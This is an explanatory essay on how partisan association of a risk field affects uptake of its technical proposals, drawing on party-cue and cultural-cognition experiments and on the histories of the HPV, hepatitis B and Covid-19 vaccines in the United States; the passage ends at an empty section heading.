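# Ideological Coding of Risk Fields and the Adoption of Their Technical Proposals

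## What ideological coding is and how it can affect a technical proposal

Ideological coding is the public association of a danger, or a remedy for it, with one political or cultural group, so that supporting the remedy signals membership of that group. Psychologists and political scientists have studied it mostly in the United States, in disputes over climate change, vaccines, guns and nuclear power, and the same question now arises about AI safety. Ideological coding may lead people to refuse an effective, inexpensive remedy because of who else supports it. This is hard to show in a given case, because remedies that divide the political parties also tend to cost money or hurt some industry, and either would be enough to explain a refusal.

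House fires are a convenient example because, at least in the United States, they aren't associated with a political party. The *risk field* here includes firefighters, insurers and the engineers who burn sofas in laboratories, along with their research and the rules they draft. A *technical proposal* is one specific device, method, standard or rule from the field, such as a rule that every bedroom in a new house must have a smoke alarm wired to the others. *Uptake* is what people then do about the proposal. Towns write the rule into their building codes, builders install the alarms, and householders leave them switched on. A poll in which 80% of people approve of smoke alarms measures approval, which takes less effort than uptake.

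Suppose that one party's candidates put smoke alarms in their campaign advertisements, the other party's radio hosts begin to mock them, and after a few years a visitor can guess how a family votes from whether it has one. The alarm works as before, but it now has an ideological coding. If the parties later switched positions on alarms, that would be *recoding*. The coding may cover the whole field of fire safety, so that one party's supporters distrust anything a fire officer recommends, or it may apply to wired alarms but not to fire extinguishers. Pollsters usually track it through the *partisan gap*, the difference in percentage points between the two parties' supporters on the same question.

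### What coding is easily confused with

Fire engineers can disagree about which type of sensor a bedroom needs. If their answers can't be predicted from how they vote, this is an ordinary disagreement over facts, and better tests should narrow it. Strong ideological coding may cause the disagreement to persist despite better tests.

Builders may oppose the wiring rule because they would pay for the wire. If cost is the reason, the opposition should come from builders of both parties, and it should weaken if someone else pays. In practice, financial and partisan opposition often mix. An industry with something to lose can pay for the advertising that makes a proposal partisan, and the proposal may stay partisan after the industry has lost interest in it.

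One party may also care more about a proposal than the other. Suppose 85% of each party's supporters want the alarm rule, but one side ranks it among its top concerns and the other ranks it fortieth. The parties would differ widely in a survey of priorities but not in a survey of support. Indifference slows a proposal down because half the politicians will spend no effort on it, but it gives nobody a reason to take down an installed alarm. Coding can give people that reason, because they then count the other side's enthusiasm against the alarm itself.

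### Identity-protective cognition

*Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (Kahan et al., 2016) helps explain why people might judge a safety device by who supports it. One person's opinion has little effect on a large danger. A voter who is wrong about climate change does not alter the climate, but voicing a view that friends or fellow churchgoers reject may quickly do that voter real harm, because people treat such views as evidence of character. Each individual therefore benefits from judging evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their own group, even though everyone is worse off when all do it. This habit is called identity-protective cognition.

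Ideological coding of a field can easily affect how people judge its technical proposals. When people see evidence that a proposal works but notice that accepting it would put them at odds with their own side, they look harder for flaws than they otherwise would, and they discount the expert as well as the evidence. Being good at reasoning doesn't prevent this. Kahan and colleagues argue that people who are good with numbers and scientific argument use those skills to explain away unwelcome findings, and so end up the most divided. If they are right, responding to suspicion of a field with more data will often fail to persuade people.

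Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory seems to predict far more conflict than there is. Americans do not divide by party or culture over medical X-rays or the magnetic fields around power lines, for example. The researchers argue that trusting one's own group normally leads people towards sound science, because every large group contains doctors and engineers who say much the same thing. This process goes wrong when contemptuous slogans, which they call "culturally antagonistic memes", tie a position on a risk to a quarrel about how people ought to live.

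They tested the idea on the Zika virus, which had not yet divided Americans into opposing camps. They measured the cultural outlooks of a general sample of American adults and had them read material about the virus. When the material linked Zika to global warming in inflammatory terms, people with opposing outlooks reacted in opposite ways, and these reactions reversed when it linked Zika to unlawful immigration instead. Because the disease was the same in both versions, this is good evidence that coding can come from outside a danger and need not reflect anything about it. However, the experiment measured feelings and beliefs about the virus, so it doesn't show how many people would go on to refuse a remedy.

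### Party cues

Even people with no political position to defend may judge a proposal by a party cue, meaning information about which party or leader supports it. They may rely on this shortcut because few people can assess a sensor specification, while most can tell which politicians usually share their goals.

The best-known experiments on such cues are the four that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003). For the opening study Cohen recruited 48 strongly liberal and 31 strongly conservative students, later discarding the data of seven, and gave each an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Half read about a generous plan: almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The others read about a strict one, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of eighteen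 months. Both plans lay beyond anything that real American states offered. The report also stated either that 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House supported the plan, or the reverse, with matching quotations from politicians. Students then gave their own support on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). The averages were these:

| Plan and its backers | Liberal students | Conservative students |
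|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Strict, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Strict, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals backed a strict plan when Democrats did, and conservatives backed a generous one when Republicans did. Once students knew where the parties stood, Cohen found no sign that liberals leaned towards the generous plan or conservatives towards the strict one. The plans' content did have one effect that Cohen had not predicted. Both liberal and conservative students rated a plan more highly when its backers seemed to be acting out of character, so under Republican sponsorship the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the strict one 3.70. This extra weight given to unexpected endorsements may matter for a field that hopes to shed its ideological coding.

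Three further studies addressed doubts about this result. Without party cues, liberal students preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31, so they had understood what they read. With cues, they preferred a strict plan from Democrats (5.00) to a generous one from Republicans (3.20), and students who knew more about welfare followed their party just as closely. Conservatives who saw both plans side by side showed the same reversal. They also remembered about ten details of the plans with or without a cue, which is evidence against the idea that cues merely make people read lazily.

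In the last study, Cohen described a job-training programme to 49 liberal students and asked them to write signed editorials about it, supposedly to inform policy makers. With no cue about the party's position, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those told that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it. The cue changed how the students understood the programme, so that they thought more of menial work and low pay and less of useful training. Cohen expects the effect to be largest when the thing being judged is ambiguous and the group's view seems relevant to it. An unfamiliar technical proposal is ambiguous almost by definition, and ideological coding makes the group's view seem relevant.

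The students did not notice the party cue's influence on them. In the opening study, they rated the details of the plan at 5.71 out of 7 as an influence on their view, and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. People surveyed about why they reject a proposal will therefore tend not to mention a party cue, even when it influenced them.

These results may not apply broadly, because the participants were students, a few dozen at a time, whom Cohen had picked for strong views, and most of the cues described parties that were nearly unanimous. The main later challenge came from the political scientist John Bullock. In two experiments he reported in 2011, even a modest description of a policy moved people's opinions at least as much as the party cue did, and the cues did not stop participants from thinking about the policy. Other work falls between Cohen's findings and Bullock's.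 In an experiment that Adam Berinsky published in 2009, with 4,019 American adults, switching from united party opposition to united support raised approval of a military intervention by 12 to 22 points, while changing the reasons for it and the likely casualties moved approval by 5 to 12 points.

Cohen's students had a fairly full description of the welfare plans and followed the party anyway, so the amount of information cannot fully explain the difference between these findings. Cohen's choice of committed partisans probably explains part of it. Cohen's claim that cues wipe out the effect of content looks too strong as a general rule. The claim that cues can shift opinion about as much as large changes in content is better supported, and an effect of that size is already serious for a technical proposal. Cues can also turn people against a proposal. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist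 at the University of Bristol, told Physics World that much of the opposition to a climate policy measure rests on the other party's support for it.

### Solution aversion

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike its best-known remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) named this tendency in *Solution Aversion* and tested it in four studies.

One of the four studies was correlational. In it, 60% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats agreed with the science of climate change. Republicans expected climate remedies to do more economic damage than Democrats did, and people who expected more damage were more sceptical of the science. But the scepticism could also cause the expectation of damage, since a person who doubts the warming will naturally think the remedy is a waste.

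Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes a well-known experiment by Campbell and Kay. Participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, together with a proposed remedy. For some the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and for others it was the free market, such as innovative green technology. Campbell and Kay then asked how much warming the participants themselves expected. Among Republicans, 22% of those who had read about regulation expected a rise at least as large as the one in the statement, compared with 55% of those who had read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

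Only 40 Republicans took part, so the two percentages represent about 12 people out of 22 and 4 out of 18. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 to 61 percentage points. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the effect exists, but almost no reason to trust the estimate of its size.

Campbell and Kay found a similar pattern with air pollution, where people who believed more strongly in free markets were more willing to acknowledge the health risks when the remedy suited them. They also looked for the effect on the left, with a study of violent break-ins. NeuroLogica Blog's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014) quotes the results from the paper. On an index of the problem's severity, supporters of gun control averaged 0.21 when the proposed remedy fitted their views and −0.55 when it ran against gun control, a drop of about one standard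 deviation. Supporters of gun rights leaned the opposite way, but less clearly. Because the effect also appeared among supporters of gun control, it can't be explained just by conservatives being more hostile to science. According to Duke Today, the three experiments each had between 120 and 188 participants, and the researchers called for larger samples.

Later evidence is mixed. Four preregistered experiments on compulsory diversity training produced a reaction much like solution aversion. Results have been weaker for messages about climate, the subject where the idea began. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Campbell and Kay, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten raised donations to environmental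 causes, and hardly any worked better on one party than on the other. A related idea, that appeals to patriotism and other conservative values win conservatives over to environmental protection, failed in a preregistered replication by Voit and colleagues in 2026, according to FORRT's entry on *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* in an online atlas of replications. A disliked remedy may still breed doubt about a problem, but these results make it unlikely that a field can undo a 30-point partisan gap by describing a different remedy for a few minutes.

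Solution aversion can occur without ideological coding. Campbell told VICE News that the effect concerns personal ideology, not group membership, so a committed believer in free markets who had never met another one should show it too. Coding plays a role when the public associates a whole field with a single remedy. If a conservative has only heard climate researchers propose a carbon tax, they will associate a proposal for better batteries with that tax.

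If people oppose a proposal because of solution aversion, a different kind of remedy should help, whoever proposes it, but if they are responding to party cues, the same remedy needs a different sponsor.

### A change of venue

All of this depends on people knowing that a proposal exists and who is behind it, and often they do not. When an agency of specialists updates a technical standard, for example, most of the public does not know about it and so does not take sides. The place where a proposal is decided, whether an agency, a legislature, a court or a company, is its *venue*.

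In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain policy change through venues. A small community of experts and officials can control a subject for decades while outsiders think of it as technical and broadly beneficial. Opponents who lose inside that community have a reason to look for another venue, where different people decide and different arguments count. To get a hearing there, they describe the subject differently, for example as a moral question or a threat to families. The new description draws in new participants, who spread it as they take the dispute to further venues. Each step makes the next one easier, which is why policy can stay stable for years and then change within a few.

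Moving a technical proposal from an agency to a legislature changes what the public hears about it. Legislators vote by name and by party, so each vote signals where the parties stand. Reporters cover the conflict, and campaigners supply the slogans that Kahan and colleagues regard as the trigger for identity-protective thinking. Kahan and colleagues contrast two vaccines used in the United States against sexually transmitted viruses that cause cancer. Health agencies added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements with little controversy, while the HPV vaccine went before state legislatures and became the subject of a partisan fight.

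A proposal may fail in a legislature without any ideological coding, because committees, crowded calendars and the many points at which a bill can be stopped make it harder to get anything through there. Causation can also run in the other direction, when a proposal reaches the legislature because people were already arguing over it.

### Telling a coding effect from cost or merit

If sales of wired smoke alarms fall in counties that vote for one party, ideological coding might be the reason. But those counties might also have older houses, where wiring costs more, or the alarms might go off during ordinary cooking.

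A label experiment addresses this by keeping the object the same and changing only its apparent associations. Labels are assigned at random, so cost and merit are equal across the groups. The coding effect is the change the label produces among one party's supporters minus the change it produces among the other's. In Cohen's first study, moving the endorsement of the strict plan from Republicans to Democrats raised liberal support by 3.15 points and lowered conservative support by 1.86, a coding effect of about 5 points on a scale that spans 6. Other experiments have applied the method to light bulbs with an environmental sticker and to arguments about the HPV vaccine from advocates with different apparent values.

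Experiments that vary a proposal's party label give firmer evidence of cause than any other method. They are weaker evidence of what happens outside the experiment, where people hear many labels over several years and have to pay for what they choose. A label may also convey accurate information about the proposal. A conservative who learns that Democrats back an unfamiliar rule may reasonably infer that it involves more regulation than the summary suggests, and react to that likely content. Experimenters can reduce this problem by describing the proposal fully, as Cohen did, but participants may still suspect that something is missing. Comparisons between parties are also unreliable in small samples. Party correlates with age, religion and region, so an effect that seems specific to Republicans may actually reflect churchgoing.

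Matched comparisons use data on actual uptake. The analyst looks for two cases alike in most respects except their coding, such as two vaccines for the same age group, or one technology in two countries, and checks whether the coded one fared worse. This method captures factors that experiments leave out, such as money, law and time. Its weakness is that no two cases match completely. The vaccines will differ in price or in how hard the manufacturer lobbied, and an analyst who already believes in coding can usually find a pair that shows it. Checking the order of events helps, because a partisan quarrel cannot have started a fall in uptake that began before it.

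A single law can sometimes provide a partly matched comparison. When a legislature ends a subsidy for one low-carbon technology and keeps it for another, the same members have voted on the same day under the same budget, so a general shortage of money or dislike of subsidies cannot explain the difference. If the technology that lost its subsidy was also the cheaper way to cut emissions, cost-effectiveness is a poor explanation too. Local interest could still explain the difference, because members protect factories in their own districts, and a technology with plants in the right places can survive whatever its ideological coding. To separate local interest from coding, an analyst can check how members voted when their district had no such plant, or when it had one and their party disliked the technology.

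## Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses: hepatitis B and HPV in the United States

Hepatitis B virus can cause liver cancer, and human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer. Both viruses spread through sex, and each has a vaccine that protects people vaccinated before exposure. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended both vaccines for routine use in the young, and each state then decided whether to require them for school. States adopted the hepatitis B requirements with little controversy, but HPV proposals failed in nearly every state.

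According to NEJM Journal Watch, Schwartz and Easterling found that eight years after the CDC recommended each vaccine, 36 states and the District of Columbia required the hepatitis B vaccine, while one state and the District required the HPV vaccine. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, reports that hepatitis B coverage stayed at 90% of children while state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine. When Kahan wrote, 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series.

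### How HPV left the usual route

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame the difference on how Merck brought its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, to the public. In their account, a new childhood vaccine is normally added to a state's list of vaccines required for school by a public health board, to which the legislature has delegated the decision. The process is slow, but insurers and federal programmes pay for the vaccine in the meantime. Most parents first hear of it from a paediatrician they chose.

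Merck first asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for fast-track review of its HPV vaccine. Fast-track review is reserved for treatments of serious diseases, in this case cervical cancer, so the FDA's approval in June 2006 covered only women and girls, and the CDC recommended the vaccine only for girls of 11 and 12. Vaccinating only girls, just before puberty, against a sexually transmitted infection was new, and it drew attention from newspapers and magazines. Time wrote of a "promiscuity" vaccine, and The Village Voice ran an article called "The Slut Shot".

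Merck also paid for a national campaign, run through Women in Government, to have legislatures require the vaccine. Kahan and Landrum describe the group as well known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Michigan legislators introduced a bill three months after the FDA's approval. Gollust and colleagues report that 23 more states had considered a requirement by 2010, but Colgrove (2010), in *School Mandates for HPV Vaccination*, found bills to make the vaccine compulsory in 41 states.

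In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered that schoolgirls receive the HPV vaccine. Perry was popular with religious conservatives, so his unexpected endorsement might have weakened the vaccine's ideological coding, as unexpected sponsors did in Cohen's welfare experiment. Reporters then found that Merck had given money to Perry's campaign, and soon afterwards that it was funding Women in Government. The Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone received a dose under it, and Merck stopped its lobbying. New Mexico's legislature passed a requirement, but the governor vetoed it. Virginia enacted one after Merck agreed to open a Gardasil factory there.

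Kahan attributes Merck's haste to competition from GlaxoSmithKline's Cervarix, a rival HPV vaccine still awaiting approval. Under ordinary review, the FDA would probably have approved vaccination for both sexes within three years, and it did approve Gardasil for boys in 2009. Religious conservative groups had said publicly that they would not oppose approval if states did not make the vaccine compulsory. But during a three-year wait, some girls would have caught a virus that the vaccine could have stopped. Kahan and Landrum leave open whether Merck's choices were necessary for public health.

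Their description of the usual route may also be too simple. *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, a systematic review of interview studies, describes school requirements as mostly a matter for state legislatures. If so, HPV would have come before elected politicians in many states whatever Merck did. Still, the ordinary administrative process was at least possible in some places, since Rhode Island's health officials used it to add the HPV vaccine to school requirements in 2015.

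### When the advocate shares the reader's values

An experiment from the time of the dispute shows how such a campaign could divide people. For *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,538 American adults in April and August 2007. They had already scored the participants on two scales of values. Twelve statements measured hierarchy against egalitarianism, including the claim that social problems come from the decline of families where the man works and the woman stays home. Another eighteen measured individualism against communitarianism, such as the claim that society works best when people take responsibility for their own lives.

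All participants read that some public health experts favoured vaccinating every girl and that others opposed it. One group of 254 gave their views straight away, while another 252 first read a short argument for each side. The argument in favour was that the vaccine protects against the virus types behind 70% of cervical cancers, that the FDA had found it safe, and that girls need it before they become sexually active. The argument against was that the vaccine does not protect against the causes of the other 30%, that cervical cancer is rare, that the vaccine could have side effects, and that vaccinated girls might feel safe enough to have sex without condoms.

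The remaining 1,032 participants read the same arguments, each under a photograph of an invented professor and a list of his books. Pretests had established which values people attributed to each of the four professors, all white men. The one seen as a hierarchical individualist was credited with *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and the one seen as an egalitarian communitarian with *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. Kahan and colleagues assigned professors to arguments at random.

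They combined answers to seven questions into a score from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning that a person sees more risk and less benefit in the vaccine. The table gives their model's estimates for people moderately far from the average on both scales.

| What participants saw | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
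| Arguments without advocates | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Advocates matched: each group's own kind argues the side it leans towards | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Advocates crossed: each group's own kind argues the opposite side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both advocates equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Balanced information more than tripled the gap, and attributing the arguments to advocates with the expected values widened it further. When the advocates switched sides, the gap shrank to its original size. People with the other two combinations of values showed much the same pattern. The text of the arguments never changed, so the difference between the two pairings of advocate and argument is a coding effect, as defined in the previous section.

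Swapping the advocates' positions did not make the vaccine more popular overall. Hierarchical individualists saw less risk and egalitarian communitarians saw more, so the average risk score of the two groups was about 2.85 either way. The shifts offset each other partly because the statistical model fits a single effect of shared values for everyone. Reading a debate at all had a larger effect on the average, raising it from 2.31 to 2.81, and made even the vaccine's natural supporters warier. Among those who saw advocates, values and the choice of advocate together explained only 7% of the variation in scores.

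Kahan and colleagues advise against staging such reversals in real life, because people who suspect manipulation may take it as proof that the case is weak. They cite Perry's order as an example. They prefer that people with varied values argue sincerely on both sides, which the last row of the table roughly simulates.

The experiment did not include the hepatitis B vaccine or a group told that experts agreed. It therefore only indirectly supports Kahan and Landrum's further claim that parents of all outlooks would have accepted the HPV vaccine on a paediatrician's advice.

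### News of a controversy

In *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues (2010) tested whether apparent agreement affected support for requiring the HPV vaccine. In the summer of 2009, when the vaccine was rarely in the news, they gave 598 American adults one of two invented news reports about a proposed requirement. In one report, politicians and medical experts supported the requirement. The other described political and medical conflict but gave no reason for anyone's opposition. Support for requiring the vaccine was 37.3% among people who read about agreement and 22.8% among those who read about conflict.

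Altering a few sentences produced a large drop of almost 15 points, but identity-protective cognition may not be the cause. Readers who learn that doctors disagree have a sensible reason to hesitate, and Gollust and colleagues could not separate the effect of medical opposition from that of political opposition. Controversy also did not create all the reluctance, since most people who read that everyone agreed were opposed or neutral. Only 50 participants were eligible for the vaccine or had an eligible daughter, too few to show whether the reports changed anyone's plans to get it.

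The reports did not change people's support for vaccines in general, so in this case a dispute over one technical proposal did not immediately spread to the rest of its risk field. But people read only one report, once, which is weak evidence about what years of such coverage might do.

### Other explanations

If Americans opposed requiring the HPV vaccine for school simply because the virus is sexually transmitted, they should have opposed requiring the hepatitis B vaccine too. The two vaccines do differ in several ways that might matter to a parent, so Kahan goes too far when he argues, in a post for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that any argument against the HPV vaccine applies just as well to the hepatitis B vaccine.

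The public perceived the two vaccines differently. In Fred Hutch's *HPV vaccines work* (2015), Schwartz said the hepatitis B vaccine had been presented more as protection against a liver disease. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood, which makes it easier to discuss without mentioning sex. Some officials and doctors interviewed in the studies that *Barriers and facilitators* draws on objected to an HPV vaccine requirement because children don't catch HPV in a classroom. Children rarely catch hepatitis B there either, so the objection should have counted against both requirements, but people may have thought of it only once sex was already the subject.

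Cost probably played a small part. The CDC's *Vaccination Coverage Among Adolescents Aged 13–17 Years* (2022 edition) shows that from 2015 to 2021 teenagers on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were more likely to have had an HPV dose than those with private insurance. Uninsured teenagers were the least likely, so price did keep some families away, but it doesn't explain well why the insured majority were reluctant. These figures don't measure what a requirement would have cost state budgets, and the comparison with hepatitis B doesn't show that either.

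Age is a more serious difference. The CDC came to recommend the hepatitis B vaccine for infants, whose parents do not have to think about their child's sex life, whereas the HPV vaccine is given at 11 or 12. IDWeek's *Study* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 31 paediatric practices to start HPV vaccination at 9–10 or at 11–12. By age 13, 61.6% of children in the early group had received all their doses, compared with 45.1% in the later group. Some of that difference must come from the early group's two extra years to finish. Age alone can't explain the missing school requirements for the HPV vaccine, though, because 21 states required the meningococcal vaccine, which is also given at 11 or 12, within eight years of its recommendation.

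Gardasil was also new. Doctors had used hepatitis B vaccines since the 1980s, years before states began to require them, while Michigan's legislators were considering Gardasil within months of its approval. So the comparison does not rule out novelty as a cause of the early resistance. But states moved quickly on the chickenpox vaccine, which was also fairly new. The FDA licensed it in 1995, and eight years after the CDC recommended it, 38 states required it. By 2014 Gardasil was no longer new, but Virginia was still the only state that required HPV vaccination.

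Distrust of Merck is the hardest of these explanations to separate from coding. Critics pointed out that the company had made Vioxx, a painkiller it withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks. In a 2007 poll that *How Did We Get Here* cites, about 70% of Americans agreed that drug companies put profits ahead of people. Merck also makes hepatitis B and chickenpox vaccines, so its name alone was not enough to defeat a requirement. But the lobbying and the payments to politicians were specific to Gardasil and could have angered voters of either party. The same campaign produced both the scandal and the partisan quarrel, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

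At least one other vaccine is a counterexample to each of these explanations taken alone, but a combination is harder to dismiss. The HPV vaccine was the only one of the four that was at once new, intended for children near puberty and aimed at a virus people associated with sex. The 2010 experiment makes it likely that coding added to the resistance, but these cases don't establish that HPV requirements would have passed as quietly as those for hepatitis B if Merck had not lobbied the legislatures.

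### Coverage and requirements in 2025 and 2026

Twenty years after Gardasil's approval, *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States* (Mohamed and Karimi, 2026) lists only Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and the District of Columbia as requiring the vaccine.

Voluntary uptake still recovered considerably. In the CDC's surveys, the share of teenagers aged 13 to 17 with at least one dose rose from 60.4% in 2016 to 71.5% in 2019 and 76.9% in 2021. It has stayed near that level since, and Pingali, Yankey and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccination Coverage Among Adolescents Aged 13–17 Years*, put it at 77.7% for 2025, with 63.4% up to date on the whole series. Boys have nearly caught up with girls, with first-dose coverage of 76.6% compared with 78.7%. The rise in completed series since Kahan's 2013 figures looks somewhat larger than it was, because in December 2016 the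 CDC cut the number of doses from three to two for children who start before 15.

HPV coverage remains about 11 percentage points below coverage for the two other vaccines children get at the same age, the meningococcal vaccine (89.0%) and the tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough booster (88.8%). The CDC researchers quoted in CIDRAP's *HPV vaccine uptake in US teens hasn’t increased in 4 years* said one possible reason is that every state requires the booster for school and most require the meningococcal vaccine. Moss and colleagues (2016), in *School Entry Requirements and Coverage of Nontargeted Adolescent Vaccines*, linked school requirements to coverage gains of 22 points for the booster and 24 for the meningococcal vaccine between 2007 and 2012.

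HPV requirements made hardly any difference in the same study. Only Virginia and the District of Columbia had them at that time, and both let parents opt out so easily that Schwartz called the rules "toothless". Political opposition may reduce uptake even where a proposal passes, if legislators weaken it to get the votes. Rhode Island, which adopted its requirement administratively, had the highest HPV coverage of any state in 2025, at 94.1%. It also leads the country in meningococcal vaccination and buys childhood vaccines for all families, so the HPV requirement probably explains only part of its high coverage.

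Teenagers in mostly rural areas are 12 percentage points less likely than those in mostly urban areas to have had a dose of HPV vaccine, but about equally likely to have had the booster. Rural Americans lean Republican, so lasting ideological coding could produce this pattern. Fewer doctor visits could also produce it, if rural families go mainly for the vaccines that schools require.

Hepatitis B coverage among kindergartners was 94% in the 2025–26 school year, according to MLO's *CDC publishes U.S. kindergarten vaccination trends*, though the vaccine is now part of a wider dispute over federal vaccine policy.

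## Covid-19 vaccines and the mRNA method

Gollust and colleagues found no sign that news of the HPV vaccine dispute turned people against vaccines in general. But the dispute over Covid-19 vaccines spread, first to the mRNA method used in two of them and then to older childhood vaccines. It was also surprising that many Republicans came to refuse the Covid-19 vaccines, since a Republican administration had funded them.

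In May 2020 Donald Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme that funded several vaccines at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which would work. The first two to succeed came from Moderna, which took federal money for development, and from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech. Pfizer paid for its own development but had a federal order worth almost $2 billion. Both vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for building proteins inside cells. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for one piece of a virus. The recipient's cells briefly make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. A manufacturer can target another virus by changing the instructions while keeping most of the production process, which makes the method attractive for future epidemics.

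### How refusal became Republican

The first three rows of the table come from Pew Research Center polls that asked people whether they would definitely or probably get a vaccine. The last row gives the share who had received one, from *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

| Date | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
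| May 2020 | Would get a vaccine | 79% | 65% | 14 points |
| September 2020 | Would get a vaccine | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| November 2020 | Would get a vaccine | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| October 2021 | Vaccinated | 91% | 62% | 29 points |

Enthusiasm for a Covid-19 vaccine fell equally in both parties over the summer of 2020. Many Democrats feared that Trump would rush out an unsafe vaccine before the November election. Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president, said in an October debate that she would take a vaccine if doctors advised it, but not if Trump did.

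An experiment from the same month suggests that the vaccines could instead have been coded as Republican. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, asked 14,946 American adults how likely they were to take a free, safe and effective vaccine, and varied who had endorsed it. About two-thirds of those who saw no endorsement said they were likely to. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9 points on average, though it rose among strong Republicans and fell among Democrats. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease specialist, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

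The FDA authorised both mRNA vaccines in December 2020, after Trump had lost the election, so a Democratic administration ran most of the vaccination campaign. Trump had a dose privately in January 2021 and recommended the vaccine on Fox News in March. Baxter-King and colleagues found that by that spring, among people still unvaccinated, 79% of Democrats but only 45% of Republicans said they were likely to get the vaccine.

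The change of president can't fully explain the gap, which was already 14 points in May 2020. *Why are some people reluctant to be vaccinated for COVID-19?*, a survey from May and June 2020, also found a strong association between party and vaccine intentions. Although Trump funded the Covid-19 vaccines as president, his anti-vaccine tweets from years earlier may have contributed to the gap. *Antecedents of Vaccine Hesitancy in WEIRD and East Asian Contexts* describes an experiment with 316 participants, run after the 2016 election, in which reading these tweets made his supporters more hesitant about vaccines.

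### Deaths in Ohio and Florida

If party affected who got vaccinated, it should also have affected who died. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) tested this by linking 538,159 deaths of people aged 25 or over in Ohio and Florida, from 2018 to 2021, to the states' 2017 voter files. Florida's file lists each voter's registered party. For Ohio, the study used the party whose primary the person had recently voted in. Because these records predate the pandemic, people's opinions of the vaccine could not have affected which party they were assigned to.

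The researchers used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many deaths there would have been in each county, party and age group without a pandemic. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded that estimate. They then compared Republicans and Democrats of the same age in the same state and week.

| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
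| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points (6.0 to 9.3) |

Both states opened vaccination to all adults in April 2021. The gap appeared that summer and widened in the autumn. It was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost absent in those with the highest.

The timing and geography fit an effect of vaccine refusal, but the researchers did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone died of. Republicans and Democrats may have differed in health, insurance or behaviour in ways that mattered more once the Delta variant arrived. Such differences are plausible because *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (2026) reports that political ideology had become more predictive of Americans' health during the 2010s. Mask-wearing is another possible explanation. The parties had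 disagreed about masks well before April 2021 without a gap in deaths between their voters in these two states, but private habits may have mattered more as governments relaxed their rules.

*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. This seems to contradict the finding that there was no early gap between Republican and Democratic voters, but the virus may have killed both groups at similar rates within those counties. Wallace and colleagues' data support this explanation. Before April 2021, excess deaths were higher in counties that later had low vaccination rates, by about the same amount for voters of both parties.

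Two details should limit confidence in the 7.7-point figure. Nearly all the difference came from Ohio, while the gap in Florida was small and mostly not statistically significant. The study's 2022 draft, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, also gave a larger gap of 10.4 points after vaccines became available. The study is good evidence that party became associated with deaths once vaccines were available, but weaker evidence of how many deaths vaccine refusal caused.

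### Whether Republican endorsements could narrow the gap

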